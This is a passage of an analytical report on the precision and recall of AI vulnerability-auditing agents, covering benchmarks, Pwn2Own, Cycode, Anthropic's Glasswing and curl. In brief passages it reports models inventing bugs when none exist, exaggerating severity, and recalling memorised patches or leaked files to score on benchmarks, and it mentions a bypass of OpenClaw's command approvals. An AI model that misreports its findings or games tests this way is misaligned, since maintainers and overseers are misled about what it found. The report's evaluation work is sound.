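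*Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, argues that reading code cannot in general prove that a service is open to the internet without a login, because that depends on how the service is deployed. The lab's tool, AI-Infra-Guard, therefore checks running services against more than 1,400 rules for known flaws in AI components. It uses language-model agents only where a finding requires an understanding of code or behaviour. The report also argues that the most severe risks in AI components are seldom injection flaws, and more often open access to expensive computing or leaked credentials. If so, a lab whose agent scored perfectly on the InfraScope benchmark could still be exposed to many serious risks.

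### Why InfraScope missed 45 flaws

InfraScope often missed flaws because it never opened the relevant file. Dong and colleagues limited it to three rounds of inspection per repository, and DeepSeek sometimes ended a round early. InfraScope missed the most flaws in GPT-SoVITS, a program for cloning voices. Several files in the program's web interface and audio processing pass text from the user into system commands, and InfraScope ran out of rounds before it reached them. With a higher limit, it reported these flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

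A lab can run more rounds, but it may not know whether they are worthwhile. The researchers knew because their pool already contained the missing flaws. An operator auditing a new repository has no such pool, and a search that stops after three rounds with a short list of well-tested findings looks much the same as one that has covered everything. A record of which files the agents opened would at least show which ones they skipped.

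InfraScope also missed some unsafe loading because the code was spread over modules that its map of the code had not marked as relevant. The map assigns each file a role, such as loading checkpoints or serving requests, which determines what the agent reads first. Human annotators agreed with the exact role about 52% of the time on average, and with the broader category 67% of the time. Dong and colleagues caution that many disagreements reflect unclear module boundaries rather than a wrong description.

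In a case study on OpenClaw, Dong and colleagues gave InfraScope a known way around the project's command approvals and had it look for similar weaknesses elsewhere in the project. It found two, one in the handling of approved scripts and one in the voice feature for the chat service Discord. It then started searching irrelevant modules, because the researchers had not designed the categories in its map for software like OpenClaw. They noticed this in the log and corrected the map by hand, after which InfraScope found a third flaw, in the Android app.

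Claude Code had looser guidance and used seven times as many tokens, but it still missed 44 flaws in the pool. So a broad search also failed to find all the flaws, at least with this model.

### Agent Audit and the choice of benchmark

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports much higher recall for a scanner designed for software built around language-model agents. The scanner found 40 of 42 flaws with six false positives, a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. It is a static analyser with 57 rules, not an AI agent, and it scans 22,000 lines of code in under a second. Some of the rules check configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. General-purpose analysers mostly ignore these files.

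Zhang and colleagues also built the benchmark. Its 22 samples contain 42 flaws and are drawn from known CVEs, patterns seen in real agent code and attacks on MCP configurations. Ten of the flaws concern MCP configurations and 12 concern exposed credentials. Semgrep, a popular general-purpose analyser, found ten of the 42, with no false positives. It does not cover the MCP flaws and found only one of the exposed credentials, so more than half of the flaws are of kinds it could hardly detect.

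When the same people write a scanner's rules and choose the flaws it is tested on, recall mostly measures how completely the rules cover the flaws those people thought of. For example, one of Agent Audit's two misses was a flaw for which Zhang and colleagues had not yet implemented the rule. A kind of flaw they never thought of would be missing from both the rules and the benchmark, so it would not lower the score. Testing a scanner this way is not improper, and one made for agent software should beat one that wasn't.

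The precision figure has a different weakness, which is that the samples contain so many flaws. If a scanner with recall $r$ examines code that contains $F$ flaws and raises $A$ false alarms, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rF}{rF + A}$$

The scanner's precision on the benchmark is $40/(40+6)$, or 87%. If the same amount of code had contained a tenth as many flaws and produced the same number of false alarms, the same scanner would have found about four flaws, and its precision would have been $4/(4+6)$, or 40%. Ordinary repositories probably contain far fewer flaws per line than samples chosen to illustrate flaws, so the scanner's precision on them is unlikely to be as high as 87%.

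The InfraScope benchmark also comes from the tool's own developers, whose judgement affected the choice of references and the labels. But it uses complete, real repositories, and many of the flaws it includes were previously unknown. Its 35% recall is therefore more informative than Agent Audit's 95%, though both figures depend on the list of flaws used to calculate them.

Testing auditors on flaws that their own developers did not pick would help. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces LiLCVE, a collection of 116 known flaws in language-model software that researchers can run and test automatically. A language model plays a part in the exploit in 41 of them, and the other 75 are flaws in the surrounding software. LiLCVE tests repair, so its evaluation of 20 combinations of agent and model does not measure whether they could have found the flaws.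 It could also serve as an independent test for auditors, but its flaws are public, so a model may have read about them in training.

### AI against AI at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which researchers attack fully patched products live on stage, so nobody has to take a finding on trust. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative. The Berlin event in May 2026 had four categories for AI products, and contestants attacked ten of the 13 targets on offer. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, lists the attempts day by day. Over the three days, 26 were against AI products:

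| Category | Attempts | New flaws | Partly known | Already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Codex, Claude, Cursor) | 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Local inference (LiteLLM, LM Studio, Ollama) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA (Megatron Bridge, Container Toolkit) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI databases (Chroma, Oracle) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The exploit worked in 23 of the 26 attempts. Coding agents are finished applications rather than AI infrastructure, but the other three categories had a similar success rate, with 13 of 15 attempts succeeding. According to Childs, contestants found 47 unique new flaws across the whole contest, including flaws in operating systems, browsers and business servers.

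Most teams had help from AI. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), written by someone who took part in the private disclosures for some of the AI targets, reports that every team in those sessions had used a language model at some stage. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, while others used AI mainly to develop the exploit or write the required paper. Trend Micro's full contest report adds that a small number of teams worked entirely without AI. Neither account identifies which flaws an agent found, so the 23 successes are results for skilled people using tools of their choice.

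The contest results are also weak evidence of precision. Teams discard everything that didn't work, including the false positives, before they bring an exploit to the stage, and they withdrew an unexpectedly large number of entries before their turn. Everyone in the disclosure sessions reported a high false positive rate in the discovery phase, though Trend Micro gives no numbers.

Trend Micro's author is not worried about the dead ends, arguing that ordinary bug hunting also has many and that AI's speed matters more. That is reasonable for a contestant, who needs only one working exploit and can then drop the remaining leads. Several teams found many exploits for Megatron Bridge and needed only one. A lab auditing its own software has more work to do, because it wants to fix every real flaw and has to check the whole list to find them.

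The same author suspects that the harness matters more than the model. The InfraScope benchmark partly supports this. A better harness, apparently running the same model, doubled precision and eliminated most of the token use, but did not find more flaws.

Trend Micro concludes that every AI product that was successfully exploited had trusted input from an external tool or protocol without checking it. These flaws are real and were demonstrated on stage, but InfraScope's false positives and OpenClaw's invalid reports also involve an AI product accepting something from outside and acting on it. A filter that discards every candidate of the form "this software trusts its plugins" would remove many invalid reports, but it would probably have removed some prize-winning exploits too.

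### The 38 findings in MLflow

In September 2026 the security company Cycode launched an AI scanner and published test results that include MLflow, a widely used program for tracking machine-learning experiments and storing models. According to Cycode's *Introducing Agentic Code Scanning*, the test covered old versions of six real applications, each with a published CVE, and four practice applications with deliberate flaws. The scanner found all six CVEs, including two missing authorisation checks that none of the rule-based analysers in the test detected. Cycode says it used an affordable open-weight model but doesn't name it.

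In *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026), Cycode's chief technology officer, Ronen Slavin, says the scanner produced 87 raw candidates on MLflow and reduced them to 38 findings after merging duplicates and tracing each to its cause. He doesn't say how many of the other 49 were duplicates and how many were false, so 38 out of 87 doesn't measure the scanner's precision. The reduction is still useful, because a single rule in a conventional scanner produced 573 hits on the same code, two of them in the file with the known flaw.

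Apart from the known CVE, which is presumably among them, the 38 findings are still candidates rather than confirmed bugs. The only named checker for the others is Cycode's own scanner, and Smith mentions no confirmation from MLflow's maintainers.

Some of the findings may also be old. Cycode scanned a version of MLflow chosen because it was vulnerable, so the list could include flaws that the maintainers have since fixed. Slavin gave three examples of extra findings, and two match the type of a flaw that was public before the launch. One is a zip slip, where a malicious archive writes files outside the intended folder. Snyk's *Arbitrary File Write via Archive Extraction (Zip Slip) Affecting mlflow package* (2026) describes such a flaw, public since March 2026, and credits a different finder. The other involves symbolic links, files that redirect a program to another location, and Snyk's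 *Symlink Attack Affecting mlflow package, versions [,3.8.0rc0)* (2026) dates from January. A match in type doesn't prove they are the same flaws, because a large program can contain several of each.

The lack of public confirmation so far is weak evidence against Cycode, because maintainers can take a long time to fix a flaw and publish the details. Zero Day Initiative (2026) records an MLflow flaw that a researcher reported in July 2025 and that became public more than six months later, in February 2026. Only about three months have passed since Cycode's launch, so advisories for any new flaws it reported to MLflow in September might well not exist yet.

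Cycode's result on the known CVEs also calls for caution, because the six applications were the development set, which the company acknowledges using to build and adjust the scanner. Slavin told Smith that the team kept the four practice applications untouched until testing and required any improvement to hold up on them too. He answered the objection that a model might remember a published CVE by saying that nobody told the scanner which flaw to look for. In the media server Jellyfin, the scanner also followed the data through six function calls from a different starting point than the one in the public advisory. That is decent evidence that the model was reading the code, though it can't rule out some help from memory.

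The published figures come from a single run per repository, as SecurityBrief also notes, and Slavin calls them "an existence proof, not a rate". A later version of the scanner found one of the authorisation flaws again in all nine runs. This is better evidence of reliability than the original test, but the flaw is in Gitea, a code-hosting program, not in AI infrastructure.

The public evidence on vLLM, PyTorch and Ollama, which many labs and companies depend on, consists largely of individual flaws. Childs records, for example, that one team at Pwn2Own attacked Ollama with two bugs, one of them already known. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) applies fuzzing to inference servers. Individual flaws give no estimate of how many false candidates the search also produced or how many other flaws remain. The InfraScope benchmark is the best source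 for such estimates, but its targets include none of the three projects.

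## Why the share of real reports varies so widely

InfraScope's developers judged about three quarters of its candidates real. Figures for other software range widely. In one study, 98% of a tool's warnings about Java projects were false, while the security firms that review Claude's findings for Anthropic have confirmed 94% of those they checked. Better models may explain part of the difference, but the share of real reports also depends on how rare flaws are in the code, how readily the tool reports a suspicion, how many candidates someone discards before the count, and how serious a defect must be for the checker to call it a security flaw.

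### Rare flaws and false alarms

Suppose an audit inspects many places in a program, such as its functions, and a share $p$ of them contain a flaw. This share is the base rate. The audit reports a flawed function with probability $r$, its recall, and wrongly reports a sound one with probability $f$, its false alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

An audit's precision depends on how common flaws are, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. For example, an audit might catch 80% of flawed functions and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 functions are flawed ($p = 0.10$), it reports 800 real flaws and 450 false ones, so its precision is 64%. If only 100 are flawed ($p = 0.01$), it reports 80 real flaws and 495 false ones, and its precision drops to 14%. With ten flawed functions, precision is below 2%.

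The same formula in terms of odds shows what would help:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raising recall from 80% to 100% improves the odds that a report is real by only a quarter. Reducing false alarms can improve them by far more. To reach 90% precision when one function in a hundred is flawed, the audit in the example could raise only about one false alarm per 1,100 sound functions, instead of one in 20.

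The formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because real agents don't inspect functions one at a time with a fixed error rate. It helps explain why precision figures from different code are hard to compare. Agent Audit's 87% precision, for example, was measured on samples full of flaws.

The false alarm rate is also partly a choice. Cloudflare tunes its search to over-report so that it misses fewer flaws, and relies on later stages to remove the false alarms. The company has also observed that a model asked to find bugs will report some even if the code has none, and that findings hedged with words like "potentially" far outnumber the solid ones. If so, an audit will keep producing false alarms after it has found all the real flaws, and the share of real reports will fall toward zero.

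### A comparison on 24 real projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran 11 tools on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. The targets include several parts of the Linux kernel, the image-processing program ImageMagick and the Java automation server Jenkins, but no AI infrastructure. The researchers searched each target for only one of eight kinds of flaw, such as memory leaks or file paths that lead outside a permitted folder. Established software has few flaws of any one kind relative to the amount of code searched, so we should expect a high share of false warnings.

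Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), are general coding agents. Five are specialised tools that combine a language model with a fixed procedure for analysing code, and four are rule-based analysers. Li and colleagues took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in total, and classed 5,896 of them (92%) as false. The table gives each tool's false discovery rate. Arrows show the change when GPT-5.4 replaced a specialised tool's original model.

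| Tool | Type | C/C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Coding agent | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 74% | 82% |
| KNighter | Specialised | 81% → 96% | – |
| RepoAudit | Specialised | 93% → 95% | – |
| IRIS | Specialised | – | 98% → 79% |
| INFERROI | Specialised | – | 96% → 96% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised | – | 100% → 100% |
| CodeQL | Rule-based | 86% | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Rule-based | 86% | – |
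| SpotBugs | Rule-based | – | 86% |
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 100% | 93% |

A stronger model did not reliably help the specialised tools. IRIS improved a lot, and its average number of warnings per project fell from 232 to 22. It uses the model to decide which functions in a project could be dangerous, and CodeQL then traces the paths between them, so a better model gives CodeQL fewer wrongly chosen functions to trace. KNighter uses the model to write search rules from past bug fixes. With GPT-5.4, its rules matched much more code and its warnings rose from 48 to 270, but the number of real bugs among them rose by only three.

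For a simple agent with no such procedure around it, the choice of model can make a very large difference. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the same instructions and the same three Python programs. They used Bandit, a rule-based analyser, as the reference and judged by hand the findings that Bandit had not made. On Fail2ban, a program that blocks repeated failed logins, their results table gives a false positive rate of 80% for gemma3, 40% for llama3.1 and 14% for qwen2.5. One typical error was to report a standard constant for Monday as a hard-coded password or key. The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper's text gives a higher overall range than the table. All three models are also far weaker than those in current commercial tools.

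#### How firm Codex's 9% is

Only two of Codex's 22 warnings on C and C++ were false, both in the Linux kernel's memory management code. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, by the Wilson method, is 3% to 28%. On Java, seven of 22 warnings were false, with an interval of 16% to 53%. Across both groups of languages, 9 of Codex's 44 warnings (20%) were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131 (79%). Chance alone doesn't explain a gap that large, but the two products differ in both model and harness, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

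Li and colleagues also used Codex to label the warnings as real or false, including its own. An agent that misreads a function while searching could easily misread it again while grading. To test the labels, people checked a sample of 621 and found 94.4% of them correct. The sample included up to five "real" and five "false" labels for each tool and project. Codex never had more than five of either on any project, so people presumably checked all of its warnings, which makes the self-grading less of a problem.

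Codex's rates are still somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues estimate that the labels were 98.2% accurate across the full set of 6,442, which is higher than in the sample. Errors must therefore have been more common in the small groups of warnings that the sample over-represents, and all of Codex's groups are small. Three more false warnings among the 22 would raise its C/C++ false-warning rate from 9% to 23%.

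It is also unclear how serious a defect had to be to count as real. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings that the code of gpac, a multimedia project, might use a missing value. In a sample of 300, 24% were labeled real, which would imply about 1,500 such flaws in gpac. Many of these are probably coding errors that a maintainer would treat as ordinary bugs or ignore. By a maintainer's standard, the false discovery rates in the table might be even higher.

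#### What caused the false warnings

Two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand and drew up a list of causes. Codex then assigned a main cause to each of the 5,896 false warnings. People checked 425 of these assignments and agreed with 88%.

In 63% of the false warnings, the tool had flagged harmless code as dangerous. IRIS, for example, treated a routine Java operation for storing an item in a table as a point where an attacker could do damage. In another 15%, the tool had examined too little of the surrounding code. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could stop early without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released that memory. About 9% of the false warnings came from overlooking a safeguard such as an input check.

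These shares mostly reflect the tools that gave the most false warnings. IRIS with its original model produced 44% of the false warnings in the largest category. Claude Code's errors were more evenly spread: 42% were harmless code mistaken for dangerous code, 19% came from missing context, 18% from overlooked safeguards, and 15% from following a path that the program can't take. In an example of the last kind, a model treated two versions of a function in the text editor Vim, written for different operating systems, as if both could run in the same copy of the program.

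One misunderstanding can also produce thousands of false warnings. In gpac, certain functions are guaranteed to return a valid value, so the code that calls them does not check it. CodeQL did not account for this convention, which caused 4,827 of its 6,345 warnings for gpac. If a tool could use documentation, one sentence explaining the convention might have prevented these warnings, about three quarters of the total.

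Li and colleagues suggest that Codex was more precise than Claude Code because it investigated more before reporting, making 32 tool calls per warning compared with 21 for Claude Code. This is plausible, but an agent that issues fewer warnings will also have a higher ratio for the same number of tool calls. Claude Code made nearly twice as many tool calls per project as Codex. The difference in precision may therefore depend more on how much evidence each agent requires before issuing a warning than on how much it investigates.

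The programming language is a limited guide to what share of reports will be real. Cloudflare consistently saw more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory directly and can make mistakes that other languages prevent. In Li and colleagues' study, both coding agents had higher false discovery rates on Java. These results are compatible because the Java searches were for different kinds of flaw. Still, a lab can't assume that an audit of its Python code will produce a smaller share of false reports than an audit of its C++ code.

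### One system with three different rates

Precision also depends on when it is measured. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) describe an automated system, built on Claude Code, that searches live websites for flaws that earn a bounty. It tests sites from the outside, without their source code, so its results don't transfer directly to code audits. But the account is unusually useful because it gives figures for the same system at several stages.

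When the two first measured its output, about 80% of the findings were false positives. The system had claimed, for example, that harmless error messages let an attacker run code on the server. They then added a second agent whose only task was to disprove the first agent's findings, and the share of false positives fell to about 60%.

Reducing the false share from 80% to 60% can halve the number of findings a person has to read. Out of 100 findings, 20 were real and 80 false. If the second agent rejected no real findings, it had to remove 50 false ones to reach 60%, leaving 20 real and 30 false. If it also rejected five real findings, it must have removed about 57 false ones. Thacker and JD don't report how many real findings it rejected. In the conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes a trade-off that the designer of a validator can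 control: demanding stronger evidence removes more false positives but also discards more real flaws.

The third rate is much higher. Over about five months, the system's findings led to 126 reports to website owners and bounty programmes. Thacker and JD count 112 of them, or 89%, as real. Of these, 77 had been accepted or were still in progress, and 35 were duplicates. The programmes dismissed the other 14.

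An 89% success rate is hard to reconcile with a 60% false positive rate unless most of the false findings were never submitted as reports. The system's dashboard held thousands of findings at one point. Thacker and JD don't explain how they narrowed these to 126, but people presumably chose which ones to submit. The 89% therefore reflects both the agents' performance and any selection that followed, and some of the reports in progress may still fail. Without the duplicates, the share is 61%. Each of these figures is correct, but any one of them alone could mislead a reader about how well the system works.

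### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

Anthropic's 94.2% is also a figure for selected findings. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed. Anthropic has engaged six security research firms to reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, assess its severity and write the report for the maintainer. Their confirmation is stronger evidence than a label from a model that has only read the code. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm can still wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and it recommends treating the total as only one indicator of impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable.

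Anthropic counts as true positives both duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. This is practical because the firms give their verdict before maintainers decide what to fix, but it means that 94.2% is not the share of findings that led to a useful change.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the accounting. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, notes that the rate has risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic has marked about 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. It is a fair question, but the answer can't change the rate very much. Suppose that all 1,654 duplicates were among the confirmed findings. Removing them from both counts gives

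$$\frac{6{,}009 - 1{,}654}{6{,}376 - 1{,}654} \approx 92\%$$

If all 419 withdrawn findings had been confirmed but were false, the rate would fall to 83%. Findings that a maintainer won't fix could matter more, but the dashboard's totals don't count them separately.

#### Why the rate doesn't extend to all 37,966 candidates

Anthropic puts the most severe findings first for review, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample and the 94.2% rate may not hold for every candidate. If it did, almost 35,800 would be real flaws. In May 2026, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings in open-source code as high or critical. If the mix is still similar, most of the unreviewed candidates are in the lower categories, which the firms have reviewed least.

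This could bias the rate in either direction. Findings that look severe may come with better evidence, such as a repeatable crash, in which case a smaller share of the unreviewed candidates is probably real. But an agent that exaggerates will also rate weak findings as severe, and modest claims about minor bugs could be more accurate.

Based on the review results alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real. Both extremes are unlikely. Reviewing a random sample of 400 of the unreviewed candidates in the same way would determine the share to within about five percentage points.

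### Real flaws with inflated severity

A finding can be real but much less serious than the agent rates it. Anthropic published figures on this in May 2026, in its first update on Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The figures cover 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The six outside firms assessed most of them, and Anthropic assessed a small number itself.

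Of the 1,752 findings, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity. Reviewers gave the other 493 real flaws a lower severity rating. Overrated flaws were therefore about three times as common as the 165 false reports, and a team that prioritized these findings would have spent more time on minor flaws than on false reports.

Some findings would be downgraded even if the model's ratings were right on average, because the sample contains only findings that the model rated high or critical. Findings it overrated are more likely to be in that group than findings it underrated. The figures are good evidence that a high rating from the model needs checking, but they don't show how many serious flaws the model marked as minor.

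To account for the downgrades, Anthropic applied the lower rate to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical and estimated that nearly 3,900 would keep that rating. This estimate assumes that the 1,752 assessed findings are typical of the 6,202. That is much safer than assuming the rate holds for findings of every severity, but the update doesn't say how the reviewers chose the 1,752.

The firms' ratings are not final either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists up to three severity ratings for a finding, from Claude, the reviewing firm and the maintainer. Maintainers know best how people use their software and can best judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice.

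### What curl's maintainers accepted

The curl project shows how different the result can be when maintainers make the decision. Curl transfers data over networks and has more than twenty billion installations. It is not AI infrastructure, and its remaining flaws are hard to find because years of fuzzing, static analysis and paid audits have already removed many others.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos scan that someone else ran for the project in May 2026. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the scan report, the system had rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it. The curl security team spent several hours reviewing the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation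 already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

The same scan report also listed about twenty defects that were not labeled as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos was therefore good at finding defects but much worse at judging which ones mattered for security.

A larger test followed in November with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. The service uses Mythos and other Claude models, according to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026). *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 vulnerabilities that the service reported to curl.

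| Search | Claimed vulnerabilities | Accepted | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Precision for the same 45 OSS Scanner reports is 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities count and 91% (41 out of 45) if any genuine defect counts. The higher figure is close to the rate that Anthropic's outside firms report.

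This suggests that the standard explains much of the gap between curl's 11% and the firms' 94%. Anthropic uses both "real bug" and "real vulnerability" when describing the firms' work, so it is unclear how the firms would have classed curl's 36 ordinary bugs. The two sets of findings also differ in severity. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low and one as medium, whereas the firms mostly see findings with higher ratings. All 45 also come from one unusually well-tested project.

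Curl also now dismisses more of the unlikely or trivial problems that it might once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. This stricter standard alone doesn't explain the result, since ordinary bugs made up 80% of the OSS Scanner reports but only about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in 2026. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

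The reports came with reproducers, so little of the disagreement was about whether the defects existed. In an October post in the blog's *Tag Archives* (2026), Stenberg describes AI models that construct strange combinations of options that make curl behave unexpectedly. The behaviour is real, but no actual application is likely to use that combination, or if one did, its developer would notice the problem immediately. Stenberg adds that human reporters also struggle to distinguish a bug from a vulnerability.

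One of the four reports that did not describe real bugs had the issue backwards. Its suggested patch would have replaced curl's correct approach with an inferior one, creating the vulnerability the report warned about.

Results from another company's system suggest that curl itself is part of the explanation. In August 2026, Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing further to report in curl. AISLE then ran its own system and sent the project 29 reports, six of which led to CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). If all 29 claimed a vulnerability, AISLE's precision was 21%, about the same as the 20% for Mythos in May. The numbers are small, but both systems had low precision on code where flaws are rare and the maintainers judge reports strictly.

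The searches had some value despite their low precision. Before the batch of 45, an Anthropic employee had used OSS Scanner to find a high-severity flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl for a long time. That flaw would count the same as a trivial one in a precision figure.

Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain so minor. An AI lab that audits its own software might weigh them differently, because it has paid staff and may want to fix ordinary bugs anyway. In that case, the 91% is the more relevant figure. If the lab needs to know which flaws an attacker could use this week, the 11% better indicates how much sorting its engineers would have to do.

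## What the audits miss

AISLE's system found its six curl flaws after two other companies' systems had no more flaws to report. An empty report can mean that the code is clean or that the agents missed flaws, and whoever ordered the audit can't tell which from the report alone. Researchers estimate recall, the share of flaws that agents find, by testing agents on known flaws, by planting flaws, and by comparing repeated searches of the same code. Published estimates range from 7% to 96%, depending on the kind of flaw, the model, and how much information about the code the agent has at the start.

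### Known flaws

Li and colleagues also ran their 11 tools on 265 known flaws in general-purpose C, C++ and Java projects. They checked each flaw by hand and counted it as found if the tool reported the vulnerable place in the code. Codex again ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Codex | Claude Code | Best rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++: memory never released | 50 | 68% | 80% | 6% |
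| C/C++: memory used after release | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| C/C++: use of a missing value | 35 | 63% | 46% | 34% |
| **All C/C++** | 110 | 60% | 59% | 14% |
| Java: file path outside the permitted folder | 49 | 76% | 90% | 33% |
| Java: injected system commands | 11 | 18% | 45% | 18% |
| Java: scripts injected into web pages | 28 | 50% | 64% | 4% |
| Java: injected program code | 17 | 41% | 88% | 12% |
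| Java: files or connections never closed | 50 | 78% | 90% | 10% |
| **All Java** | 155 | 64% | 82% | 15% |

Both agents did far better than the rule-based analysers, though their results varied widely by kind of flaw. Claude Code found nine out of ten unclosed files but only about a third of the cases where a program uses memory it has already released. The agents also knew which kind of flaw to look for, which made the test easier than an ordinary audit, where they would have to look for every kind.

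Claude Code was less precise than Codex on current projects. Its recall on Java was higher, which is only partly explained by its reporting more. On Java it issued 382 warnings, twice as many as Codex, and found 28 more flaws. On C and C++ it issued 50% more warnings than Codex but found one fewer flaw.

#### Why the agents missed flaws

Li and colleagues trace 40 of Codex's 44 misses on C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to the agent either not realising what one of the project's own functions does, or knowing but not examining the place where the flawed code calls it. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, for example, a function reserves memory through a project-specific helper and then returns early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the helper. Missed flaws tended to be in larger files.

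Reasoning errors were less common. In ImageMagick, a function reserved memory but could return before reaching the line that released it. Claude Code found both the reservation and the release, and wrongly concluded that the code was safe.

The researchers then repeated the test for unreleased memory, this time telling the tools which of each project's functions reserve and release memory. Recall rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code, and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. The agents could mostly work out whether a path was safe once they knew what the functions did. This is encouraging for a lab that audits its own software, since its engineers have that knowledge. The gain is probably close to the best case, though, because the researchers supplied a complete and correct list. They also tried it on only one kind of flaw.

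The model was not the main limit. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit, one of the specialised tools, found two of the 110 C and C++ flaws, while Codex found 66 with the same model. RepoAudit uses the model to extract paths through the code and then applies fixed rules to them, so it loses any path that the model describes incompletely. At Pwn2Own, Trend Micro's author suspected that the harness matters more than the model, and these results support that fairly strongly for recall.

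#### Whether the models had seen the answers

All 265 flaws and many of their fixes were public, so the models may have read about them in training. Li and colleagues switched off internet search, read the agents' sessions, and found no sign that the agents relied on CVE records or patches. But a model can remember a fix without mentioning it. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that some scores on a different security benchmark were too high because agents recalled the original patches or found leaked files in their workspace.

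Li and colleagues' agents can't have found every flaw by remembering it, because they needed a list of functions to find another 11 of the memory flaws. But they may have remembered some of the flaws they found without help, and nobody knows how many.

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. N-Day-Bench uses only flaws that became public after the models' training data ends (AI Beat, 2026). Its April 2026 run accepted 47 of 1,000 advisories, and GPT-5.4 came first with a score of 83.93, which isn't necessarily a recall rate. For *DeepsecBench*, Vercel, a web-hosting company, keeps the name of the test project secret. The company chose an open-source project at a point just before its developers fixed many flaws, selected 50 files where outside input enters, and listed 231 flaws that people had judged real. The best run found 30.7% of them, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than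 a fifth.

That is far below the 60% to 80% in Li and colleagues' test. The secrecy may explain part of the gap, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute all of it to memory. Vercel's agents searched a single project with hundreds of flaws, and an agent that stops after a few dozen findings can't score well on such a test.

Any list of known flaws leaves out those that nobody has found yet, which are probably harder to find on average. So an agent that finds 80% of the known flaws in a program might find a much smaller share of the rest.

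#### Missing permission checks

The InfraScope benchmark contained no flaws that let a caller get past access controls. Semgrep, which makes the analyser of the same name, has tested agents on one important kind, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Software with this flaw fetches a record by an identifier the user supplies without checking that the user is allowed to see it, so one customer can read another's data.

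In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall of the 11 results, finding 58.8% of the flaws. GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 found 14.3%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest precision, 88.9%, but the lowest recall, 6.7%, so a lab that chose its auditor by precision alone would have picked the one that missed the most flaws.

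The exact figures depend heavily on the test. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports a recall of 38.2% for Opus 5 and 13.9% for Mythos on the same kind of flaw. But Mythos ran inside Anthropic's own harness, and Semgrep acknowledges that it can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Semgrep also sells a detection product that competes with these models. Even so, most of the results in both posts are well below what Li and colleagues found for other kinds of flaw. This may be because a missing check leaves no suspicious line of code to notice.

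### Planted flaws

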